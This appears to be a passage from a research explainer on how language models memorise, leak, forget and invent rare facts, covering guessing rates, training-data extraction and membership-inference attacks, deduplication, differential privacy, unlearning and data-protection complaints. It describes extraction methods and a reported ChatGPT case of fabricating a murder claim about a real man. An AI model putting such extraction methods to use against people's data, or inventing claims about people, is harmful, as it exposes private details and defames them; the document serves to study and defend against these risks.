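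The last column measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to make its best guess every time, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

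The last column shows how often the model gave a wrong answer among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The overall error rate is this rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly. To use invented figures, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest has the same overall error rate, 12%, as one that answers 20% correctly and guesses on 15% of the rest. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

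Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates are also based on different sets of questions. But GPT-5-mini and o4-mini each failed to answer about four-fifths of the test correctly, so this can't explain much of the gap between 25% and 97%. The gap suggests that developers have a great deal of control over how often their models guess.

### Whether text counts can reveal a guess

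If models tend to guess about rare facts, counts from the training data might help identify their wrong answers. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this with two open RedPajama models, whose training data contains 1.3 trillion tokens. They counted how often short strings from each question and answer appeared in the data.

The study measured how well each count separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, counts from the question scored only about 0.6 on general trivia. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better. Answers made of very common strings were often wrong, perhaps because the model was defaulting to stock phrases.

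Combining the counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, a simple classifier identified wrong answers with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% without the counts. On another question set, NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but a basic cutoff on the model's probability reached 64%, and the results varied widely between runs.

These counts measure how common the wording is, not how often the fact appears in the data. In their hand check, Fan and colleagues found a much stronger pattern when they counted a subject and object together. Even that method can't identify a wrong birthday for Wilma Tresk if the text searched doesn't include her obituary, because every date would have a count of zero. A search of the model's actual training data might find her name beside 9 March once and beside no other date, but only the developer can run that search for a closed model.

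## When once-seen text can be extracted or detected

Training on a text can leave traces that questions about its facts don't reveal, and privacy researchers look for them in two main ways. Extraction tests check whether a model will output training text. Membership inference tests check whether someone can tell that a particular text was in the training data, even if the model never outputs it.

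### Planted secrets

One way to measure memorisation is to plant a random secret in the training data and look for it afterwards. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the data helps a model predict those digits. After training, they ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, and calculated

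rank score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

The researchers call this score "exposure", but it is not a count of how often the model saw the secret in training. A secret ranked first out of a billion candidates scores about 30, and one ranked in the middle scores 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses someone needs to find the secret by trying candidates in the model's order.

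A secret that was never in the data has a 1 in 2^s chance of scoring s or more. For example, if a model ranks 9 March as the 20th most likely of 365 possible birthdays for Wilma Tresk, the score is 4.2. A date would rank that high by chance about one time in 18, so this result alone would prove little. But averaging over many planted secrets can reveal a very weak trace. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same score for codes planted in fine-tuning data, because the score can detect slight increases in probability even when the model never generates the code.

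The effect of planting a secret once depended heavily on the rest of the training. Carlini and colleagues trained the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, on a billion sequences of words. Planting a secret once had a negligible effect. Planting one 10,000 times raised its score to about 10, which placed the secret in the top thousandth of candidates but was still far too low for extraction.

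For a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs, adding a secret to the training data once made the secret 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four insertions the model had memorised it fully. Another small model was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which researchers had added a social security number once. Given a prompt that included the first few digits, the model completed the number.

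Training made many passes over the data, so the small models processed a secret many times even if it was inserted only once. When Carlini and colleagues tracked a secret in the financial-news model, the secret's score jumped at the start of each pass, after the batch containing it, then fell during the rest of the pass. These models were also recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models.

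### Three ways to define extraction

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines a string as "k-eidetically" memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and at most k training documents contain it. Because k is a count of documents, not occurrences, a model may have seen a string with k = 1 many times. A phone number that appears 50 times on one web page still has k = 1, however many times training passes over the page.

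In prefix-based extraction, the researcher gives the model a piece of training text and checks whether it continues with the exact words that came next. The usual test uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Some studies use 32 tokens for each, including *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which questions whether a 32-token exact match is a robust definition of memorisation. These tests require the original text, so they can find memorised passages that someone without it would be unlikely to find.

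Most of these tests have the model choose the likeliest token at every step, which gives a single yes-or-no result. Assistants usually choose tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts can produce different text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability q that one attempt produces the whole continuation. The probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is

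1 − (1 − q)^n

In one example, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation correctly, but ranked the correct next token second. A yes-or-no test that always chooses the likeliest token would therefore have missed this passage. With random sampling, the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so about 13 attempts would give a 90% chance of seeing it.

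### What came from a single document in GPT-2

People often cite the GPT-2 study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues first as evidence that language models can leak rare text. The researchers generated 600,000 texts with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ranked the texts by signs of memorisation, such as being much more probable under this model than under a smaller one, and examined 1,800. They confirmed 604 memorised examples with help from OpenAI, which searched the training data. Of these, 46 were non-news texts that named individuals, and 16 contained private people's contact details.

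Some of the memorised text came from only one document. The researchers list nine random-looking strings of this kind, but each appeared between 10 and 311 times within its document. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, but that doesn't remove repetition within a document. GPT-2 also made about 12 passes over its training data, so it processed even the least repeated of these strings about 120 times.

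A page of Reddit links allowed a more direct test of repetition because it listed some links more often than others. The largest model generated every tested link that appeared at least 33 times on the page. It failed to generate the three that appeared 8 or 17 times, even when the researchers supplied part of the link and searched more thoroughly. Over 12 training passes, 33 appearances amount to about 400 repetitions, and 17 amount to about 200.

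The study therefore shows that a model can leak text from a single document, which matters for privacy. But it is weak evidence that a model can leak text after one exposure, because GPT-2 would have trained about 12 times on even a string that occurred only once in its training data.

The attack also found only part of what GPT-2 had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a much larger search of open models, which recovered more than 30 million different 50-token sequences from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Small searches therefore greatly underestimate memorisation, but the total doesn't measure how many of the sequences were rare in training.

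### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes extraction easier. They prompted GPT-Neo models with passages from their training data and counted how often the next 50 tokens matched exactly. The share extracted rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

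- **The number of copies.** Models rarely reproduced strings that appeared only a few times, but often reproduced highly repeated ones.
- **The size of the model.** A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **The length of the prompt.** The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included many repeated passages. In a random sample of the training data, a model of similar size had memorised at least 1%. The repetition test also used only passages that appeared at least twice, so its curve doesn't include text that appeared once.

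A short text can't supply a long prompt, which limits what anyone could extract from it. If the test requires 50 tokens of output, a 300-token obituary leaves at most 250 for the prompt. Someone who already has those 250 tokens probably knows most of what the obituary says.

Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data, to check that the original models weren't just predicting ordinary text well. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Memorisation explains most of the difference, but 6% is a large error for detecting very rare memories.

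### Separating memory from prediction

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. The researchers choose texts similar to the one they want to test but known to be absent from the training data, and measure the probability the model gives to each. If there are N of these unseen texts, they calculate

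p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means that almost no unseen text scores as high as the one being tested. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 1%, for example, the researchers claim memorisation only when the p-value is 1% or less. This limit holds only if the unseen texts are a fair match for the tested one. A text can also fail the test even though the model has retained something from it.

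Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from newer entries. After a 50-token prompt, the model had to continue each passage exactly:

| Length of continuation | Matches for training passages | False-positive rate set by unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
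| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all the matches as memorisation. For 50-token continuations, there was only one apparent false positive, and that text turned out to be in the training data.

New articles may cover topics the model has more trouble predicting, so their date could account for some of the remaining gap. The 0.74% also isn't a rate for text seen only once, because many websites copy Wikipedia and the test didn't separate passages by number of copies.

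Short facts such as birthdays and addresses are especially hard to test. In the earlier invented example, one exposure raises the probability of Wilma Tresk's birthday to 1 in 100, but the model gives 1 January a probability of 1 in 50 for any stranger. In a large comparison group of people whose obituaries the model never saw, at least 1 in 365 were probably born on 1 January, and the model will give their true birthdays a higher probability than hers. A test that allows only 1 false alarm in 1,000 therefore can't detect her birthday, even though the exposure nearly quadrupled its probability.

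Longer texts can pass the test and still be impossible to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a newer, unseen book by the same author. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of it was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages were more probable than the unseen text but would still take more than 10²¹ attempts to generate.

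The researchers therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that scores above the unseen comparison and is also likely to appear within a realistic number of attempts. These percentages don't carry over to an obituary, because a famous novel is quoted all over the web. The distinction still applies, since one exposure could detectably raise an obituary's probability without making the obituary practical to extract.

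### Weak memories and the surrounding text

In ordinary use, a prompt often contains instructions or retrieved documents as well as the text to be continued. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether this extra material affects extraction. They took 50,000 passages of web text and measured the probability that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave to the next 32 tokens. They tested each passage alone, after a related document, and after an unrelated one.

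A passage counted as extractable if the model gave each token of the continuation an average probability of about 61% or more, or roughly 1 in 9 million for all 32 tokens together. Passages far above this cutoff almost always stayed extractable whatever text came before them, while those close to it often changed status. Added documents made some passages extractable, but more often they made extraction fail. Longer prompts from the original text made the results more stable.

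If an obituary seen once leaves any extractable memory, it is probably near or below such a cutoff, so one failed prompt doesn't prove that the text can't be extracted. But Satvaty and colleagues used a fixed cutoff and didn't compare the passages with unseen text, so some passages they counted as extractable may be predictable without memorization. They also didn't sort passages by how often the models had seen them.

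von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, did control the number of copies. Fill-in-the-middle training moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. Developers use this method for models that insert code into existing programs.

The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, one with this method and one with ordinary next-token training. The data included excerpts from old books, each appearing 1 to 128 times. They then prompted the models with 100 tokens from a passage and counted the next 32 as extractable if their combined probability was at least 0.1%. Across all repetition levels, about 1% of the test passages were extractable from the ordinary model and 0.7% from the other. In both models, extraction rates remained low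 unless passages were repeated many times.

The fill-in-the-middle model recalled a missing passage slightly better when given the text that followed it, but recall still depended on the text that came before. Replacing that earlier text with an excerpt from another book nearly eliminated recall, even for passages seen 128 times. The end of an obituary would therefore probably not be enough to recover its beginning.

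### Detecting that a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests for a weaker effect than extraction does. The simplest test measures a model's loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. Researchers usually report the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance.

Many early evaluations reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared texts written before a model's training data ended with texts written afterwards, so a test could score well by using dates and new topics. The random insertions in the Hubble models avoid this problem. Wei and colleagues ran four standard tests on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best score of the four in each case.

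| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one copy, all four tests scored between 0.52 and 0.58, which Wei and colleagues describe as near-random. The scores may still reflect a real trace, because chance would typically move a score by only about 0.013 if each group had about 1,000 texts, as the researchers intended. But a test that scores 0.571 ranks an included biography above an omitted one in only 57% of pairs, so it is almost useless for deciding whether a model saw a particular person's biography.

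A more powerful attack does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained extra models on random halves of a dataset. They could then compare the loss on each text between models trained with and without it, instead of using one cutoff for all texts. They trained more than 4,000 such models in total and used 128 in each attack.

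For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that trained on their data once, the scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70. A second pass raised the scores considerably. One small model scored 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same number of training tokens in both cases.

Even the one-pass scores may be too high for text that truly appeared only once, because the study's web text contains many near-copies. The models also had only 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 60 in the Hubble model, so there was less other text to dilute each passage. But these models were small, and larger models were easier to attack when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed. Few outsiders could train 128 versions of a commercial model, so the attack is most useful as an estimate of how much a less demanding one might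 achieve.

### Why a low average doesn't protect everyone

An average score near 0.5 can hide a few texts that are easy to detect. If a test could identify 10% of training texts perfectly and only guess about the rest, its overall score would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A test that detected a tiny trace in every training text could get the same score. Similarly, GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text, but it could reproduce hundreds of training passages.

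Even a low extraction rate can expose many personal details if the corpus is large. If a corpus contained a billion once-seen personal details and one in a million could be extracted, a thousand details would be exposed. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured such a rate for a current commercial model.

Unusual content is one of several things that make a text more vulnerable than average. The texts that Hayes and colleagues detected most easily tended to be longer and to contain words that are rare elsewhere. A random identification number starts with a very low probability, so a single update can raise it more. But the low starting probability also makes the number hard to generate, which helps explain how a text can be detectable but not extractable.

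Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen near the end of training were generally easier to detect. This fits the Hubble finding that models memorize text more strongly when it is inserted late in training.

Text in a small fine-tuning dataset also comes late in training, is less diluted by other data, and is often seen several times. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 patient letters and makes three passes, a detail that appears in one letter gets three exposures, all close to the end of training. *The Secret Sharer* shows, using small models, how much one inserted secret can matter under such conditions. A low extraction rate for the original pretraining data is therefore weak evidence that details in the letters can't be extracted.

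Detecting a text doesn't imply that it can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them had been in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so none could be extracted in practice. This is reassuring about extraction from small models after one pass, but detection might still reveal something sensitive, such as whether a person's record was in a dataset of patients.

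### Leaked and invented addresses

Suppose an assistant gives a street address for Wilma Tresk. Whether this is a leak depends on whether the address is correct and where it came from.

| Address given | How the model produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hers | It memorised the address from text about her | Leak |
| Hers | It guessed from her town and common street names | Correct guess |
| Another person's | It attached a memorised address to the wrong name | Leak about the other person, false claim about her |
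| Nobody's | It combined a plausible street and number | Confabulation |

All four answers can look the same, because the model has learned what addresses look like and writes each one equally fluently. Consistency isn't a reliable sign either, since a model can repeatedly give the same wrong default. A web search may show that someone lives at the address, but it doesn't show where the model got the address. The search can also miss a real leak if the source page is no longer online. GPT-2, for example, reproduced some text from pages that had since disappeared from the web.

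A single answer can also combine memorised and invented details. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one detail in a biography but not another, so it could give a person's real email address with an invented phone number. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. In *The Secret Sharer*, the wrong numbers a model ranked highest were mostly slight variations on the planted secret, such as 281265117 instead of 281265017, so a wrong address might still reveal most of the right one.

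A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could compare the probability it assigns to Wilma Tresk's real address with those it assigns to the addresses of similar people who weren't in the training data. But an address may be only about ten tokens long, and the Wikipedia experiment shows how often a model can produce strings of that length without having seen them. Finding her address in the training data would show that a leak was possible, but the model could still have guessed it from her town and a common street name.

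## Preventing or removing memory of a rare fact

Developers can limit how much a model retains from any one text during training, or try to remove the memory afterwards. Training on more data and placing sensitive text early in training both weakened memorisation in the Hubble models. Developers can also limit memorisation by removing duplicates or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to training.

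### Removing duplicates

Lee and colleagues built two tools for removing repeated text. One finds strings of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. The other looks for near-copies of whole documents by comparing the five-word runs they contain:

s = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either document)

To save time, the tool compares short signatures of the documents and flags a pair with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, where s is the similarity of the two documents. This probability is over 99% when s is 0.8 but under 2% when s is 0.6. The tool would catch an obituary reposted with a new headline, but probably not one that a journalist had rewritten.

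The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 corpus and on each cleaned version. They then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and measured how much of the output belonged to runs of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens, one pass over the data | Copied tokens, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
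| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), models generated a string that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Cutting ten copies to one therefore reduces how often a model generates the string by far more than tenfold, which helps explain why deduplication has such a large effect.

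Carlini and colleagues found that removing duplicates reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies, but not of passages with more. They suggest that deduplication tools miss some near-copies, so when a passage has hundreds of copies, enough may remain for the model to memorise it.

The method also doesn't protect text that was already unique. At best, it makes repeated private details as hard to extract as details that appeared once. It may also make useful rare facts harder to recall, since it removes copies of an obscure paper's author list as readily as copies of someone's address. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions from memory requires memorisation, but they didn't measure this effect.

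### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one part of the data can affect the trained model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

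The developer chooses the unit to protect, which could be a passage, a document or everything one person wrote. The number ε limits how much more likely one unit can make any result, and δ is a small extra allowance. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

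This guarantee suits singletons well. Suppose Wilma Tresk's obituary falls within one sequence, and a model trained without it would answer "9 March" with probability 1 in 365. Since e² is about 7.4, a model trained with the obituary can give that answer with probability at most 7.4 in 365, or about 2%. Rewording the question can't raise this limit as long as the question itself gives no clue to the date. But the model also can't reliably learn her birthday from the obituary, and the same limit applies to useful facts that appear in only one document.

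The protection weakens quickly when several sequences state the same fact, because the allowed factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε) for k sequences.

| Sequences stating the birthday | Allowed factor | Highest possible probability of 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 2 | 55 | 15% |
| 3 | 403 | no limit below 100% |

Repeated sequences count as separate units, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Even a fact stated in only one document could therefore fall outside the guarantee's useful range. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers can tell which data belong to whom. That is difficult with web pages, where many people may write about the same person.

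### How the noise hides one passage

The figures in the table are upper limits, and what a model actually learns can fall far below them. In the usual training method, each update has four steps:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, so no sequence can have more than a set influence.
3. It adds the gradients together, along with random noise whose typical size in every direction is σ × C.
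4. It uses the noisy total to update the parameters.

VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.61 for 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 sequences. If training drew evenly on all 13 trillion tokens of the dataset, it used each sequence about four times. Because each sequence's gradient was clipped to a maximum norm of C, one sequence could then push the parameters by at most 4C in total. The random noise partly cancels across updates, so along the direction of that push it adds up to about 0.61 × √100,000 × C, or 193C. A fact would need to appear in about 50 sequences, all pushing the same way, to match the noise.

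This calculation ignores changes in the learning rate and how later updates correct earlier ones, so 50 isn't a real threshold. But it shows why a model can learn common facts through noise that hides a fact seen only once. Sinha and McKenna similarly say that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact found in many.

### The cost in knowledge and accuracy

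Private training made VaultGemma much less capable than Google's ordinary models. *VaultGemma* compares it with a Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, released in 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
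| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. VaultGemma's relative drop in score is largest on TriviaQA, as we would expect if the noise mainly hides rarely stated facts.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found that private training led models to make more false claims, rather than simply fewer claims. They had models write encyclopedia articles from titles and used an automated checker to measure the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. For science topics, the share was 39.5% for the privately trained VaultGemma and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2, which was trained before Wikipedia had any of these articles, scored 39.1%.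 The checker often disagreed with human reviewers, but in a related fine-tuning test the reviewers also found more unsupported claims after private training.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 on invented facts that each appeared 1 to 60 times per pass, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none. These thresholds are probably far higher than they would be in large-scale training, because larger batches make the noise easier to overcome. A whole pass in this experiment contained only 580 statements, about a thousandth of the number of sequences in one VaultGemma batch.

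Google found no memorisation when it prompted VaultGemma with about a million training passages. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out that most of those passages probably appeared only once, so even an ordinary model would rarely reproduce them. They instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma continued 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma's training data are secret, so the researchers couldn't confirm that it had seen these passages. The result is still consistent with the model's privacy guarantee, which gives little protection to repeated text.

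*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) discusses applying differential privacy to fine-tuning. This takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. If a model has already memorised an address in pretraining, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

### What it would mean to remove a fact

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The standard of comparison is a model retrained without those data. If a fact appeared in only one text, the developer could restart from a checkpoint saved just before the model first saw that text and repeat the rest of training without it. This would remove the text's influence completely, but if the text appeared early, it would take nearly as much computation as training a new model.

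A model retrained without Wilma Tresk's obituary would still give some date for her birthday, and would be right about once in 365 attempts. A model that has successfully unlearned the date may therefore still sometimes say "9 March". If the unlearning method pushed that date's probability far below those of other dates, anyone comparing the probabilities could tell which date it was meant to hide.

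Because retraining is so expensive, most methods adjust the existing model by minimising

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss covers the facts to remove, and the retain loss is the ordinary training loss on text the model should still handle well. The number α sets the balance between them. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, compare three forget losses:

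- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. For an answer with probability p, the forget loss is ln p, which has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing p down until it damages the rest of the model.
- **SimNPO** comes from methods that train models on people's preferences, but uses only the answer to avoid. In its simplest form, the loss is −(2/β) × ln σ(−(β/L) × ln p), where L is the answer's length in tokens, β is a setting and σ is the sigmoid function. This approaches zero as p falls, so the push fades.
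- **Refusal training** makes "I don't know" the likeliest answer.

Other methods alter the model's internal state. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the state for unwanted text towards a random direction, while keeping the state for other text close to the original. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the state for unwanted text away from its original direction.

### How frequency affects removal

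Krishnan and colleagues tested whether rare facts are easier to remove. They wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people and made one sixth of them ten times as common in training as the rest, with varied wording. They trained models of 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. After training, the models could complete the biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions about the other half.

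The researchers then tried to remove facts about either the common group or an equally large rare group. They trained the model only on questions and answers, then tested it on both questions and biography completion. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent cut scores on questions about people's employers to below 20% for both groups. But the model could still complete the biographies, scoring about 20 percentage points higher for the common group than for the rare one. SimNPO gave a similar pattern.

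Removal was also less complete than the models' answers to questions suggested. In larger models, gradient ascent suppressed the answers but left more of the biographies intact. Refusal training taught the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about facts that it could still write out in a biography, and it hardly affected biography completion, which stayed at 98% or higher in both groups. When the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers, its scores on questions about people outside the target group also fell by about 25%.

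The researchers repeated the test on an assistant version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, using real facts about capitals, books and other topics. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data.

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed subjects | 226 | 185,913 |
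| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

For the same loss of general ability, rare facts were easier to remove than common ones. When the model stopped giving a common answer, it could often still judge whether that answer was true or false, scoring at least 99% of its original level. Frequency itself seems to matter, because the experiment with invented people had none of the other differences between common and rare real facts, such as how many related facts support them.

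A fact seen once should therefore be among the easiest to remove, though neither experiment included such a fact. The rare biographies each appeared at least 100 times during training, and most of the rare facts given to OLMo had more than 100 matches in its training data.

### Damage to similar facts

Wei and colleagues tested how precisely unlearning methods work on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used biographies and book passages that had each appeared 256 times in training, and tried to remove half and keep the other half. They also tested similar texts that the model had never seen.

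A perfect method would make the model treat the removed texts as the Hubble model trained without any insertions does, and leave its performance on other texts unchanged. The researchers tried RMU, RR and SatImp (a version of gradient ascent that gives some tokens more weight than others), with many settings for each. None reached this target, though SatImp came closest. All three weakened the model's memory of both the biographies it was supposed to forget and those it was supposed to keep, and worsened its performance on unseen biographies.

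The retain loss in this test used general Wikipedia text, which may have done little to protect the biographies. But when the researchers instead used the biographies and passages they wanted to keep, the overall pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did worse. The methods seem to weaken not only the details of particular people but also what similar texts share, such as the style of a biography.

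Honouring a request to remove one person's details could therefore make a model less accurate about other people. The damage might be smaller for a fact seen once, since a weaker memory should need a smaller change. But the model's memories of other rarely mentioned people are also weak, so even a small change might erase them. The Hubble test used only texts with 256 copies, so it can't show whether removing a fact seen once does less damage.

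### Testing removal when the memory was weak

Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on questions and answers about the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. This is a convenient way to create known memories, but they differ from a memory of a singleton in several ways:

- The model sees each author in several question-and-answer pairs and usually over several passes, so it learns the facts well.
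- The facts come at the end of training, so no later text has weakened them.
- The training data are already in the form of questions and answers, whereas an obituary gives the model no practice at answering questions about it.

In such a test, a fall in accuracy from high to low indicates progress. For a fact seen once in pretraining, accuracy may be close to zero at the start, so a method that did nothing would appear to succeed.

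A better test would use many singletons planted at random, such as the biographies inserted once into the Hubble models' training data. In the model used for the unlearning test, the best membership test scored 0.571 on these biographies. After successful unlearning, it should score 0.5, no better than chance. A score well below 0.5 would mean the method had made the removed biographies less probable than unseen ones, and that difference is also detectable.

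The test would need a large sample. A fall from 0.571 to 0.5 would be clear with 1,000 biographies in each group, but with 100 in each group, chance typically moves the score by about 0.04, and the trace might not be detectable even before unlearning.

Researchers should also use the prompts most likely to elicit the fact, such as the original text up to the missing detail, because Krishnan and colleagues' results show that questions alone can miss what remains in the model. Another check is to retrain the model on a few of the removed facts and see whether the others return. But for one person's birthday, no test of the answers can give much assurance, because a wrong date was the most likely answer before unlearning and still will be afterwards.

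### Erasure, correction and invented facts

Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. California gives its residents similar rights. The EU regulation doesn't cover the dead, so it wouldn't apply to Wilma Tresk, but it could apply to the living relatives named in her obituary.

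These rights are easier to apply to a database, where a company can find and change a record, than to a model. In one of its complaints against OpenAI, filed with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb said ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block other information about them.

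In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man who wasn't a public figure. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, and had mixed the claim with correct details about his family and home town.

Deleting documents may not help in such cases, because the false claim may not appear in any document. A model can still invent a person's birthday after a developer removes every text about that person. Deletion can even make errors more likely. For example, the ideal learner described by Kalai and colleagues recalls a birthday stated once, but would have to guess it if a developer removed the only document that gives it.

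## How rare facts can be made reliable

Developers want a model to answer reliably about facts that people should be able to find, such as who wrote a little-read paper. They can train the model on many rewritten versions of the document containing the fact, store rare knowledge in parameters that training on other text seldom changes, or keep the document outside the model and search for it when someone asks.

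### Rewriting documents before training

Repeating an obituary word for word in the training data doesn't add new wordings of its facts, and a model trained on only one wording of a fact often can't answer questions about it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-4 to write new text about each document. Their method, EntiGraph, first prompts GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in a document. It then prompts GPT-4 with the document and two or three of these at a time to discuss how they are related.

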